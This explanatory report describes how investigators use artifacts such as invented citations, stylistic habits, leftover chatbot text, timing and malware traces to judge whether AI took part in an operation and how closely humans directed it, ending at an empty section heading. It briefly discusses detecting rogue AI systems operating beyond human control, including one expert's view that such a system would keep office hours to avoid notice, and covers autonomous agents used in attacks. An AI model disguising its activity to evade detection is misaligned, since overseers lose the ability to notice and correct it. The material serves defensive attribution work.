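# Using characteristic model mistakes to infer how much a human directed an operation

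## What the evidence is and what it is asked to show

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an operation, such as a computer intrusion, a propaganda campaign or an online attack on a person. Investigators now have to account for large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Models from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek can also work as agents, taking actions through software tools over many steps. Investigators rarely see this happen, so they work from artifacts, which are the things an operation leaves behind, such as code, posts, file names, logs and timestamps. Some artifacts contain mistakes and habits typical of language models, and investigators use these to judge whether an AI took part and how closely a person directed it.

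In a hypothetical case, a freight company finds an unfamiliar script on one of its servers that gathers customer files and tries to copy them to a cloud storage account. The copy fails because the account number, though it has the right number of digits, doesn't belong to any account. Above each block of code is a cheerful comment such as "Now let's securely upload the results!" An analyst who has read a lot of chatbot output will suspect that a language model wrote the script. The suspicion is reasonable, but the script alone doesn't establish whether a model wrote it or how much a person directed the operation. A person may have typed the number as a placeholder and forgotten to replace it. A model may have written the script for someone who read every line except that one. Or an agent may have written and run it with nobody watching.

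The analyst's suspicion combines three questions: whether anyone used an AI, which model family (a line of related models from one developer) produced the material, and how much people directed what happened. The chatty comments are relevant to the first question but provide very little evidence about direction, since a model may write the same comments whether a person dictates every step or leaves it unsupervised. The false account number provides narrow evidence about direction. It suggests that nobody tested the script against a real account before it ran.

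### Four parts of human direction

Human direction has four parts: setting the goal, choosing the steps, approving the actions and checking the results. A person can do any one of these closely and neglect the rest. Someone who picks a freight company as the target, writes a ten-step plan and leaves an agent to run it unattended has set the goal and chosen the steps, but hasn't approved the actions or checked the results. Someone who types "find a way to make money from this server" and then clicks "yes" on every command has approved every action but done almost no planning.

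Most published scales combine these parts into a single ranking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user, and names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the paper, an "operator" directs the work personally, whereas in investigations the word usually means whoever sets up and runs an agent, at any level. The paper's most useful point for attribution is that autonomy is separate from capability. It describes one agent working at different levels with the same model, tools and request. Since a capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and a weak one may run alone on a simple task, skilful code is poor evidence that no human was in charge.

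Other schemes come closer to separating the parts of human direction. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a level at which people set the goal, success criteria and limits in advance but do not approve individual actions. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out a similar range for civilian hackers, from a person who carries out the attack with AI help to one who configures a system and then disengages. Where a person falls in this range has legal consequences.

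Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. One prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Expert sessions had more actions per prompt than novice sessions, about 12 compared with about five. A long, unbroken series of competent commands may therefore come from a person who knew exactly what to ask for.

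A person can also supervise a model without approving each action, by stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, on most individual and team plans, an automated check would by default review actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. A missing human approval may therefore reflect only the default setting.

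Both usage studies rely on Claude to classify what happened. They describe customers who are mostly doing ordinary software work, so the percentages do not carry over to attackers. But in attacks too, "autonomous" and "directed" each describe several aspects of an operation at once, and an artifact is usually evidence about only one of them.

### Why models confabulate and repeat themselves

A confabulation, often called a hallucination in the literature, is false content that a model produces as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In the follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave a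 statistical term, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a "group buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered that it didn't know.

The explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling, grammar and the layout of an account number follow patterns that appear constantly in that text, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern. If the text contains that birthday once or never, the model learns what a date looks like but not which date is right. The same process produces the number in the freight company's script, which has the correct count of digits but belongs to no one.

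Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact by comparing two tasks: producing statements, and sorting statements into valid and false. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as the sorter, counting an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

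error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and should be small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. What remains says that a model which cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false ones at roughly twice its sorting error rate. In a simplified setting the bound becomes easier to picture: the rate of confabulation is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear again and again, and models rarely miss them.

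Later training reduces the problem without removing it, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on scoring. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

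The content of a confabulation tends to be arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* includes this arbitrariness in its definition of confabulation, so repeated runs can give answers that contradict one another. A single invented number is therefore weak evidence of which model family produced it. Web search and other aids reduce confabulation, so an artifact without confabulations is not evidence of a human author.

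Habits of style are far more stable. After pretraining, developers put a model through post-training, which uses chosen examples and people's ratings to make it more useful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews research showing that models write less varied text after post-training, partly because the people who rate answers favour familiar wording. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno sent five near-identical requests for a story to four models, a thousand times each. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name some 900 times more frequent there than in a large collection of contemporary novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so they could look for a source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training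 data contained any of the 11 words. A small part of the data seems to have had an outsized effect, though the reason is unsettled.

Post-training cannot be the whole explanation. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 features and found that every model diverged on at least 15. Models that had been through instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, diverged no less than the others. All 13 overused "However" at the start of sentences, and 12 overused numbered lists.

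A habit common to every model family is good evidence that someone used AI, but poor evidence of which AI they used. Hamilton and Mimno's four models differed in how often they chose each name, but nearly all the words appeared in all four. Some habits are narrower, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 giving 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". If other models seldom choose that title, it could serve as a model fingerprint, a pattern that distinguishes one model's output from another's. Investigators can look for such patterns in more ordinary material with stylometry, which infers authorship from measurable habits of style, and with classifiers, whose accuracy varies with the conditions.

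### What an agent framework adds

A language model on its own only returns text. An agent framework is the software around it that acts on that text. The framework sends the model a request, reads from the reply which tool to run, runs it (a system command or a web browser, for example), returns the result to the model and repeats the loop. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, by reading its code and comparing the state of the disk before and after each action. They found "heartbeat" tasks that the agent runs periodically, a list of scheduled jobs, a way to start subagents for parts of a task, and an approval gate that can hold risky commands until a person authorises them.

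Features like these make an agent's activity weaker evidence that a person was paying attention at the time. A request that reaches the freight company at four in the morning may come from a job that a person specified in detail a week earlier, from a heartbeat task in which the agent picked its own next step, or from a person working at that hour. To tell these apart, Gruber and Hilgert trace each action back through the session transcript and class it as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The transcripts are detailed but misleading in places. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript records the instructions under the "user" role, so a message that looks human may have come from software. OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs after 24 hours. The same input may not produce the same traces twice,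 so an investigator cannot settle a doubtful case simply by running the agent again.

That evidence is on the operator's machine. The company that runs the model may hold provider records (the prompts, outputs and account data), but a victim can't access these either. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the owner of an attacked service has a record of the requests, while the target of a romance scam sees only the persona in the chat.

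### The kinds of evidence

Investigators working from the outside have seven main kinds of evidence. Each has at least one explanation in which the operation used no AI or did not lack human direction.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it bears on most | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | An account number, citation or software library that does not exist | AI use; whether anyone checked the result | A placeholder, a typing error or a deliberate lie |
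| Style | Stock vocabulary, uniform comments, headings in a short text | AI use; model family, given statistical comparison | A person who writes that way or tidies drafts with a chatbot |
| Coding errors | Calls to missing functions, unfilled placeholders, all the logic in one file | AI use; whether anyone checked the result | An inexperienced programmer |
| Leftover chatbot text | A polite preamble or a refusal copied along with the answer | AI use; whether anyone read the output | A false flag, meaning evidence planted to shift blame |
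| Timing | Activity all night, or posts at even intervals | Whether a person approved each action | An ordinary scheduled script; people working in shifts |
| Self-identification | An account or a code submission that names a model as author | AI use; model family | A false label |
| Network data | Connections to a model provider's servers | AI use; which provider | Unrelated use of the same service |

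*A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, by the security company ReliaQuest, covers much of this subject. It rates references to non-existent libraries or functions among the stronger single signs of AI-written code, but gives no error rates. ReliaQuest warns that attackers will remove the easy signs, such as stray formatting, and expects patterns across a whole campaign, such as dozens of near-identical malicious files within a short period, to last longer.

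*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that optimism about timing. The study examined how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and asked three experts about three groups of behavioural signs. All three doubted that timing would be useful. One expected a rogue system to keep office hours on purpose, and another thought there might be no difference to detect, since an agent in no hurry could work at a human pace. The experts put most trust in output, especially work far more thorough than the task needs and sophisticated methods used on a trivial target. The two sources address partly different questions. Forty near-identical files in an hour are good evidence of automation, which was ReliaQuest's concern, but the experts thought timing could not reveal whether a person had ordered those files. Neither ranking has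 been tested empirically, and the experts also doubted that directed and autonomous activity separate cleanly.

### Putting numbers on a sign

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how far a sign should move an opinion. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common each explanation is among similar cases. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely under both explanations, so it should not change the odds, however striking it looks.

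An operation is "autonomous" here if people set the goal and left an agent to choose and carry out the steps, and "directed" if a person chose or approved the steps along the way. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is one autonomous operation for every three directed ones. The odds that a randomly chosen operation is autonomous are then 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

The investigator first notes that the text and code have a typical model style. Suppose 95% of autonomous operations show this style, and so do 90% of directed ones, because directed operations also use models and humans only sometimes rewrite the output. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The odds that the operation was autonomous rise from 0.333 to 0.352, and the probability rises from 25% to about 26%. The investigator may now be quite sure that a model wrote the material, but has learned almost nothing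 about whether a human directed the operation.

Server logs then show activity around the clock. Suppose that 80% of autonomous operations run this way and 20% of directed ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 1.41 and the probability that the operation was autonomous rises to about 58%. This sign accounts for nearly all of the change in the probability because it is the only one that the two explanations predict differently.

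The weakest input is the 20% figure for directed operations that run around the clock. It may be too low, because a person can plan every step of an operation and easily schedule jobs to run all night. If the figure is 60%, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the final probability to about 32%. In effect, the sceptical experts in Bollinger and colleagues claim that the true ratio for timing is closer to 1.33 than to 4. An operator can lower the ratio further by making an autonomous agent pause at night.

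The base rate matters just as much. With 1 autonomous operation for every 19 directed ones, the original two signs would give only an 18% probability that an operation was autonomous. Nobody knows the real ratio for attacks. One practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that company network defenders do not record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the breach. Anthropic estimated that 73% of agent actions on its public API had a human in the loop in some way. That estimate counts single actions, not operations, and comes from general customer traffic. Used as a base rate, it would give odds of autonomy of about 1 to 2.7, close to the made-up starting point.

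A subtler mistake can arise when several signs appear together. On the question of whether anyone used an AI, suppose the script has five stylistic marks: chatty comments, an emoji, needless headings, a numbered list and a stock phrase. Each occurs in 80% of AI-written scripts and 20% of human ones, a ratio of 4. An investigator who multiplies the five ratios gets 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024. That turns odds of 1 to 3 into about 341 to 1, a probability of more than 99%.

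The multiplication is valid only if finding one mark in a script makes the others no more likely, both among AI-written scripts and among human-written ones. Marks of style seldom meet this condition. Suppose the 20% of human scripts that have chatty comments come from programmers who learned from similar tutorials and who also use the other four marks. All five marks then appear together in about 20% of human scripts, not the 0.03% given by the multiplication. If the marks also occur together in AI-written scripts, the five have a joint ratio of about 4, the same as one alone, and the probability of AI use is about 57%. Real cases will fall between these extremes, and finding out where requires counting how often the marks occur together in scripts of known authorship.

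Adding more marks of style helps even less in judging how much a human directed the operation. The marks share a cause, a model writing the text and nobody rewriting it, which is almost as common in directed operations as in autonomous ones. Treating five of them as independent would wrongly raise the earlier 26% to 30%. Round-the-clock activity justified a separate multiplication only because it has a different cause, the agent's schedule.

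## Invented citations and leftover chatbot text in documents

Style reveals little about how much a human directed the work, but an invented fact seems to reveal more. If a legal brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the obvious inference is that nobody looked the case up, so people neglected at least the checking part of directing the work. Documents are a good place to test this inference because their authors often have to explain such errors to a judge, a client or the press. These explanations come close to ground truth (independent knowledge of what happened), although authors have reasons to make themselves look good.

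### Court filings with invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases.

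Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026, Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin largely credits to better models and tools.

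The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the database in October, when 1,492 of its 2,184 cases came from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database listed the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the lawyers' cases. It identified a tool in 117, and about half of those were ChatGPT or another GPT model. The model family often remains unknown even after a court has looked into an invented citation.

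The database can't show how strongly an invented citation points to AI. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed, but leaves out the wider set of fake citations. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often people cite non-existent cases without AI. Lee (2026) similarly warns that a case's inclusion in a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, does not establish that anyone used AI.

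### How the errors got in

In some cases the simple inference is right. A defence lawyer in New Mexico appealed a murder conviction with a brief containing witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 for contempt (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). He told the justices that he had not checked ChatGPT's summary against the trial transcript (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

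A Calgary lawyer filed an appeal argument that a contractor had drafted with a language model. It cited seven non-existent cases, nearly half of those in its list of authorities. Mach (2025) reported in *ABCA says lawyer who banned firm from using AI tools responsible* that the lawyer bans generative AI at his firm and that the contractor may have lied to him about using it. When opposing counsel couldn't find the cases, the lawyer at first suggested typographical errors. In *Reddy v Saroya* (2026), the Court of Appeal of Alberta ordered him to personally pay C$17,550 plus tax. The judges pointed out that court rules require a link to each authority or a copy of it, and that following this rule would have exposed the false cases immediately. An investigator could have correctly inferred from the false citations that nobody had properly checked them, but would have been wrong to infer that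 the lawyer had used AI. A contractor working on a hack or a propaganda campaign could also hide the use of a model from the client.

People can also falsely claim that an assistant used AI without their knowledge. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer, suspended in 2023, who falsely blamed an intern for invented cases. He had discovered the problem before the hearing but had not told the court, so the false citations remained before the court even though someone had checked them.

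The clearest counterexample comes from a copyright suit that music publishers brought against Anthropic. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025) explained under penalty of perjury how a false citation entered an expert's testimony. A lawyer on Anthropic's side found a real statistics article through a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. When the legal team checked the citation, they opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the expert's point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the errors in the title and authors.

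In its order, which Libertarian Guide quotes, the court called this a plain AI hallucination but accepted that the article existed and that a human had found it. The court still considered the failed check a serious concern. The expert and the lawyers had read the article, but an outsider who saw only the title and the authors might have concluded that a model had invented it and that nobody had tried to open it.

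Invented citations can get past larger reviews too. In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy judge that a motion contained invented authorities. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the firm's staff had not followed its rules on AI and that its ordinary citation checks had also missed the errors. When the firm reviewed its other filings in the matter, it found clerical errors unrelated to AI.

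### How much a surviving error reveals

These cases allow a more exact version of the inference. Let *c* be the share of comparable documents in which somebody checks the citations, and *m* the chance that a check fails to remove a particular error. If the error is still there at the end, the probability that somebody checked is

cm / (cm + 1 − c)

With made-up values of *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the probability that somebody checked is about 9%, so the simple inference that nobody did is nearly right. If the document instead comes from a firm that checks 90% of its filings (*c* = 0.9), the probability rises to 47%. If the error is also easy to miss, with *m* at 0.6, the probability rises to 84%, and the investigator should expect that a check took place and failed.

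The value of *m* depends on the kind of error. Anyone who looks up a wholly invented case should quickly find that it doesn't exist. But a reader who goes straight to the article may not notice a wrong title on a working link, as in the Anthropic suit. The number of errors also matters. Seven missing cases are stronger evidence against a real check than one wrong title, but those seven errors are not independent, since a checker who misses one may have skimmed the whole list.

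Some checks also rely on another model. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. People may not check effectively even after a direct warning. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

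Nobody has measured *c* or *m* for covert operations. The safest conclusion from a surviving confabulation is that no check caught and corrected that detail. It provides less evidence about whether anyone tried to check, and almost none about who set the goal or chose the steps.

### When nobody establishes the origin

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little and couldn't explain where the cases had come from, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that a commercial tracker had nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. Such trackers can make the link between invented citations and AI look stronger than it is, because the people compiling them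 may already assume it.

An English case shows how hard it is to rule out human error. A senior prosecutor, recording her reasons for continuing to prosecute a child, referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 decision that does not exist. She later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The claimant's lawyers argued that the real case did not contain the legal points she had attributed to the false one. Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but did not say how the citation had arisen.

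The lawyers' argument suggests a rough test for whether a false citation was a human slip. When a person gets a digit wrong or half-remembers a name, the citation usually still resembles one for a real source that supports the point. If the supposed original doesn't support it, a slip is less likely. The test is better at casting doubt on a claimed slip than at ruling out AI, because Claude's false citation in the Anthropic suit also led to a real article that supported the point.

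*The Guardian* understands that the false case came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may have used AI without intending to. This could also happen during proofreading, since Social Science Space found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools in Charlotin's database. The English case also shows that approval does not always include checking. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after the senior prosecutor made it, and the false case stayed in the record.

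### Two government reports

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a report for the Australian government on a compliance system for welfare recipients. The report cited academic work that does not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Christopher Rudge, an academic who studies welfare law, suspected AI hallucinations. Deloitte then disclosed in a revised version that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ran in the government department's own cloud account. Rudge responded that this was "no longer a 'strong hypothesis'" (RealKM, 2025, *Deloitte AI report*).

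In a letter of apology that did not mention AI, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The disclosure supported the inference about AI use, and the letter supported the one about checking.

The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025, had similar errors, but no comparable admission followed. It cited more than 500 studies and other sources, seven of which did not appear to exist, according to a NOTUS investigation republished in Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised to hear of the study credited to her. The White House press secretary called the problems "formatting issues", according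 to AFP's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*. Experts considered the false titles a hallmark of AI, and a corrected version replaced them with sources that supported the report's findings, according to Tuquero's *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (2025).

Seven invented sources out of more than 500 is less than 1.5%. Such a small share could mean that people wrote most of the report and asked a chatbot to fill a few gaps, or that a model supplied far more of the references and someone removed most of the false ones.

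Replacing false references can also hide the use of AI, because later readers won't see them even if a model wrote the surrounding argument. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had been cited to support, which the court called a cover-up.

### Citation markers and stray prompts

*The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that some web addresses in the "Make America Healthy Again" report's references also contained a more specific clue, the string "oaicite". This is part of a placeholder that ChatGPT puts in its answers where a source link should appear. The chat window normally turns the placeholder into a link, but the raw text can come along when someone copies the answer elsewhere.

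The citation marker "oaicite" points to an OpenAI product, whereas an invented study could come from any model or from a person. Someone probably copied the text by hand from a chat window, which would put a person at one step of the process, but the marker's survival suggests that nobody cleaned up the result. ChatGPT can attach the marker to real pages, so it does not show that the source is false. Nor does it show that ChatGPT wrote the surrounding sentences. Anyone can also type the marker to make text look as if it came from ChatGPT. Citation markers also appear in malicious code.

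A prompt left in a document can show more about human direction because it preserves part of what the person asked for. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a British case in which a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would focus on a knife offence and meet the higher harm category for sentencing. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline and told Copilot to aim for the highest sentence. Copilot wrote the text, but the officer chose its source material, emphasis and purpose, which a reader could not have learned from signs of AI style in the finished statement.

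Leftover prompts have exposed influence campaigns, which are covert efforts to sway public opinion. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future described CopyCop, a network of websites linked to Russia that used language models to rewrite news articles. Some of the published articles still contained instructions to give the story a particular political slant. These instructions showed that nobody had read those articles carefully before publication, but also that people had set the editorial line. The lack of checking therefore did not mean that a model had chosen the campaign's aims.

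### Influence campaigns under close direction

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. OpenAI could see how the operators used their ChatGPT accounts. The Russian operators used an invented persona to run the Social Research Center, a front organisation in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

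Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents. In most cases OpenAI did not see them producing campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An analyst who tested the centre's articles for AI style could therefore have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the operation didn't use AI. The internal reports, which were the best evidence of a human chain of command, never appeared in public.

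The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the Iranian operators used seven fake journalist personas and nearly 100 articles. They pitched articles to news outlets under the false names and used ChatGPT for large numbers of social media comments. From the comments alone, the campaign might have looked like an unattended bot. The personas and pitches suggest that people chose the steps, even if they did little to edit the text.

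OpenAI's records also have limits. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. People reporting to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. The records are good evidence of what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, but checking the claims in those reports required evidence from outside the accounts.

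## Signs of AI authorship in malicious code

People who write malware, which is software made to spy on, damage or take over computers, almost never have to explain themselves, whereas lawyers and consultants who submit invented references usually do. Analysts therefore have to judge from the code whether AI wrote it, usually without an admission or provider records to check their answer against. They look for much the same signs as in documents, such as needless explanation and references to things that don't exist. Code also offers evidence that documents lack, because if a program can't run, nobody had successfully tested that version.

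### Which signs survive compilation

Language models write many comments (notes in code for human readers), often explaining what any programmer would see at a glance, and may add emojis, headings and numbered steps. For *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) interviewed two researchers at the security company Expel about these signs. Aaron Walton finds scripts full of emojis or Russian comments when unpacking malware. Marcus Hutchins found emojis throughout code from a state-backed group and says he could name the exact model from the code alone. He did not explain how, or say whether anyone confirmed the answer, and emojis alone seem too common across models to identify one. Classifiers trained on code of known authorship are a better way to test such a claim.

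Many malicious files are scripts, which computers run directly from readable text, so all of these signs remain. A compiler translates the source code of other programs into machine instructions and discards the comments.

| Sign | In a script or source code | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory comments | Visible | Gone, unless the program carries its own source code |
| Emojis and headings | Visible | Remain only in messages that the program displays or logs |
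| Numbered phases and status messages | Visible | Remain if the program logs them |
| Placeholder values, such as "John Doe" | Visible | Remain if the program uses them |
| Calls to functions that do not exist | Visible; the script fails when it reaches them | Rare, because compilation normally fails |
| Invented account numbers and web addresses | Visible | Remain, because the compiler treats them as ordinary text |
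| Project and file names | Visible | Sometimes remain in debugging information |

Compiling a program normally exposes calls to functions the model made up, but it doesn't check whether web addresses are real, so an invented one can remain in the finished program.

The most useful signs of AI authorship that remain in malicious code are often debug strings, the messages that help a programmer follow what a program is doing. The security company Elastic found strong signs of AI assistance in the debug strings of PHANTOMPULSE, a compiled program for controlling infected computers.

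### Twenty-two thousand suspicious files

The security company Arctic Wolf searched several malware repositories for files from February 2025 to February 2026. It wrote YARA rules, which pick out files containing particular text or structures, to find typical traces of language models, and these matched 22,331 files. Two rules for emojis produced 30% and 9% of the matches. Another 15% came from rules for malware that contacts a language model while running or contains a key for doing so. Those matches show that the malware uses AI, but not that AI wrote it.

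Because the rules select files that have signs of AI, the study can't show how many AI-written files lack them. Arctic Wolf also doesn't say how often the rules match human-written files. If AI-written files are rare, even a fairly accurate rule can return about as many human-written files as AI-written ones. Suppose a hypothetical repository holds a million malicious files and AI wrote 2% of them. A rule that catches half of the AI-written files and wrongly matches 1% of the others would return 10,000 AI-written files and 9,800 human-written ones.

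Arctic Wolf's researchers then read 92 scripts by hand. More than half had file names beginning with "deepseek_", apparently because people saved the model's output under those names and never changed them. The researchers chose the 92 partly for their distinctive attribution markers, so this proportion is not an estimate of DeepSeek's share of the whole collection. Anyone can also change or imitate a file name. One program was named "deepseek_rootkit" in its logs and installation paths, but bugs prevented it from hiding other software on a computer, which is what a rootkit does.

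A stronger clue was the word "citation" with a number in square brackets, which Arctic Wolf found in comments and in the code itself. DeepSeek inserts these markers when it searches the web. Like the "oaicite" string in the American health report, they point to a particular product and suggest that someone copied an answer without cleaning it up. Here that person had probably asked the model to look up technical details for the malware.

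The language of the comments may also reveal something about that person. Arctic Wolf grouped samples by language and found that the Russian ones were the most mature and included working ransomware. The English group was the largest and ranged from working password stealers to scripts that could never run. Portuguese and Brazilian samples often had emojis in their comments. Models tend to answer in the language of the prompt, so these differences can remain visible despite the model's own style. But anyone can ask a model to write Russian comments, so language is easy to use as a false flag.

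Some of the failed scripts tried to load Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing program for Windows, as though it were a Python library, so Python stopped with an error before any malicious code ran. Arctic Wolf interprets these scripts as the work of beginners who prompt, paste, fail and try again until something works. On that reading, a person was closely involved but couldn't judge the output, though an investigator might take such a basic mistake as a sign of an unattended model. Hutchins's tests fit Arctic Wolf's account, since the models mostly gave him malware that didn't work when he posed as an unskilled attacker.

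Arctic Wolf linked only about 1.4% of the files, or roughly 310, to known state-backed or financially motivated groups. The true share could be much higher. Skilled developers are more likely to remove emojis and stray comments, so the rules would miss much of their work. Arctic Wolf also warns that code from the same model looks similar whoever requested it, which obscures the habits that analysts once used to recognise a group.

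### How few samples came from attacks

A file in a malware repository may never have attacked anyone. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, examined 405 files that involved AI in some way. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on the company's customers' computers. The rest were mainly researchers' demonstrations, tests of security products and ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

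Even the 12 are not a count of AI-written malware in real attacks. Seven were variants of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which several researchers think a language model partly wrote. Another was a fake recipe application, and Unit 42 included one more because it arrived with lures that used AI branding.

Unit 42 also treats FunkSec's pace of seven versions in six days as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence on its own, since a programmer making small changes can easily rebuild a program several times a day. The amount of code that changed between versions would be more informative.

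Given these figures, a file with an AI style in a public repository is more likely to come from a researcher or a security test than from an attack. However, 3% would be the wrong base rate for the script on the freight company's server, because the company already knows that someone attacked it. The analyst needs to know what share of scripts used in real attacks come from a model, which neither Arctic Wolf nor Unit 42 measured.

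The count is also old, since Unit 42's endpoint data ended in June 2025, and it covered one company's customers. In November 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, by Unit 42 researchers Dekel and Fakterman, described campaigns in which attackers had used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. Those campaigns left what the researchers call "distinct operational traces", so the low 2025 figure may no longer hold.

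### Invented accounts in a cloud intrusion

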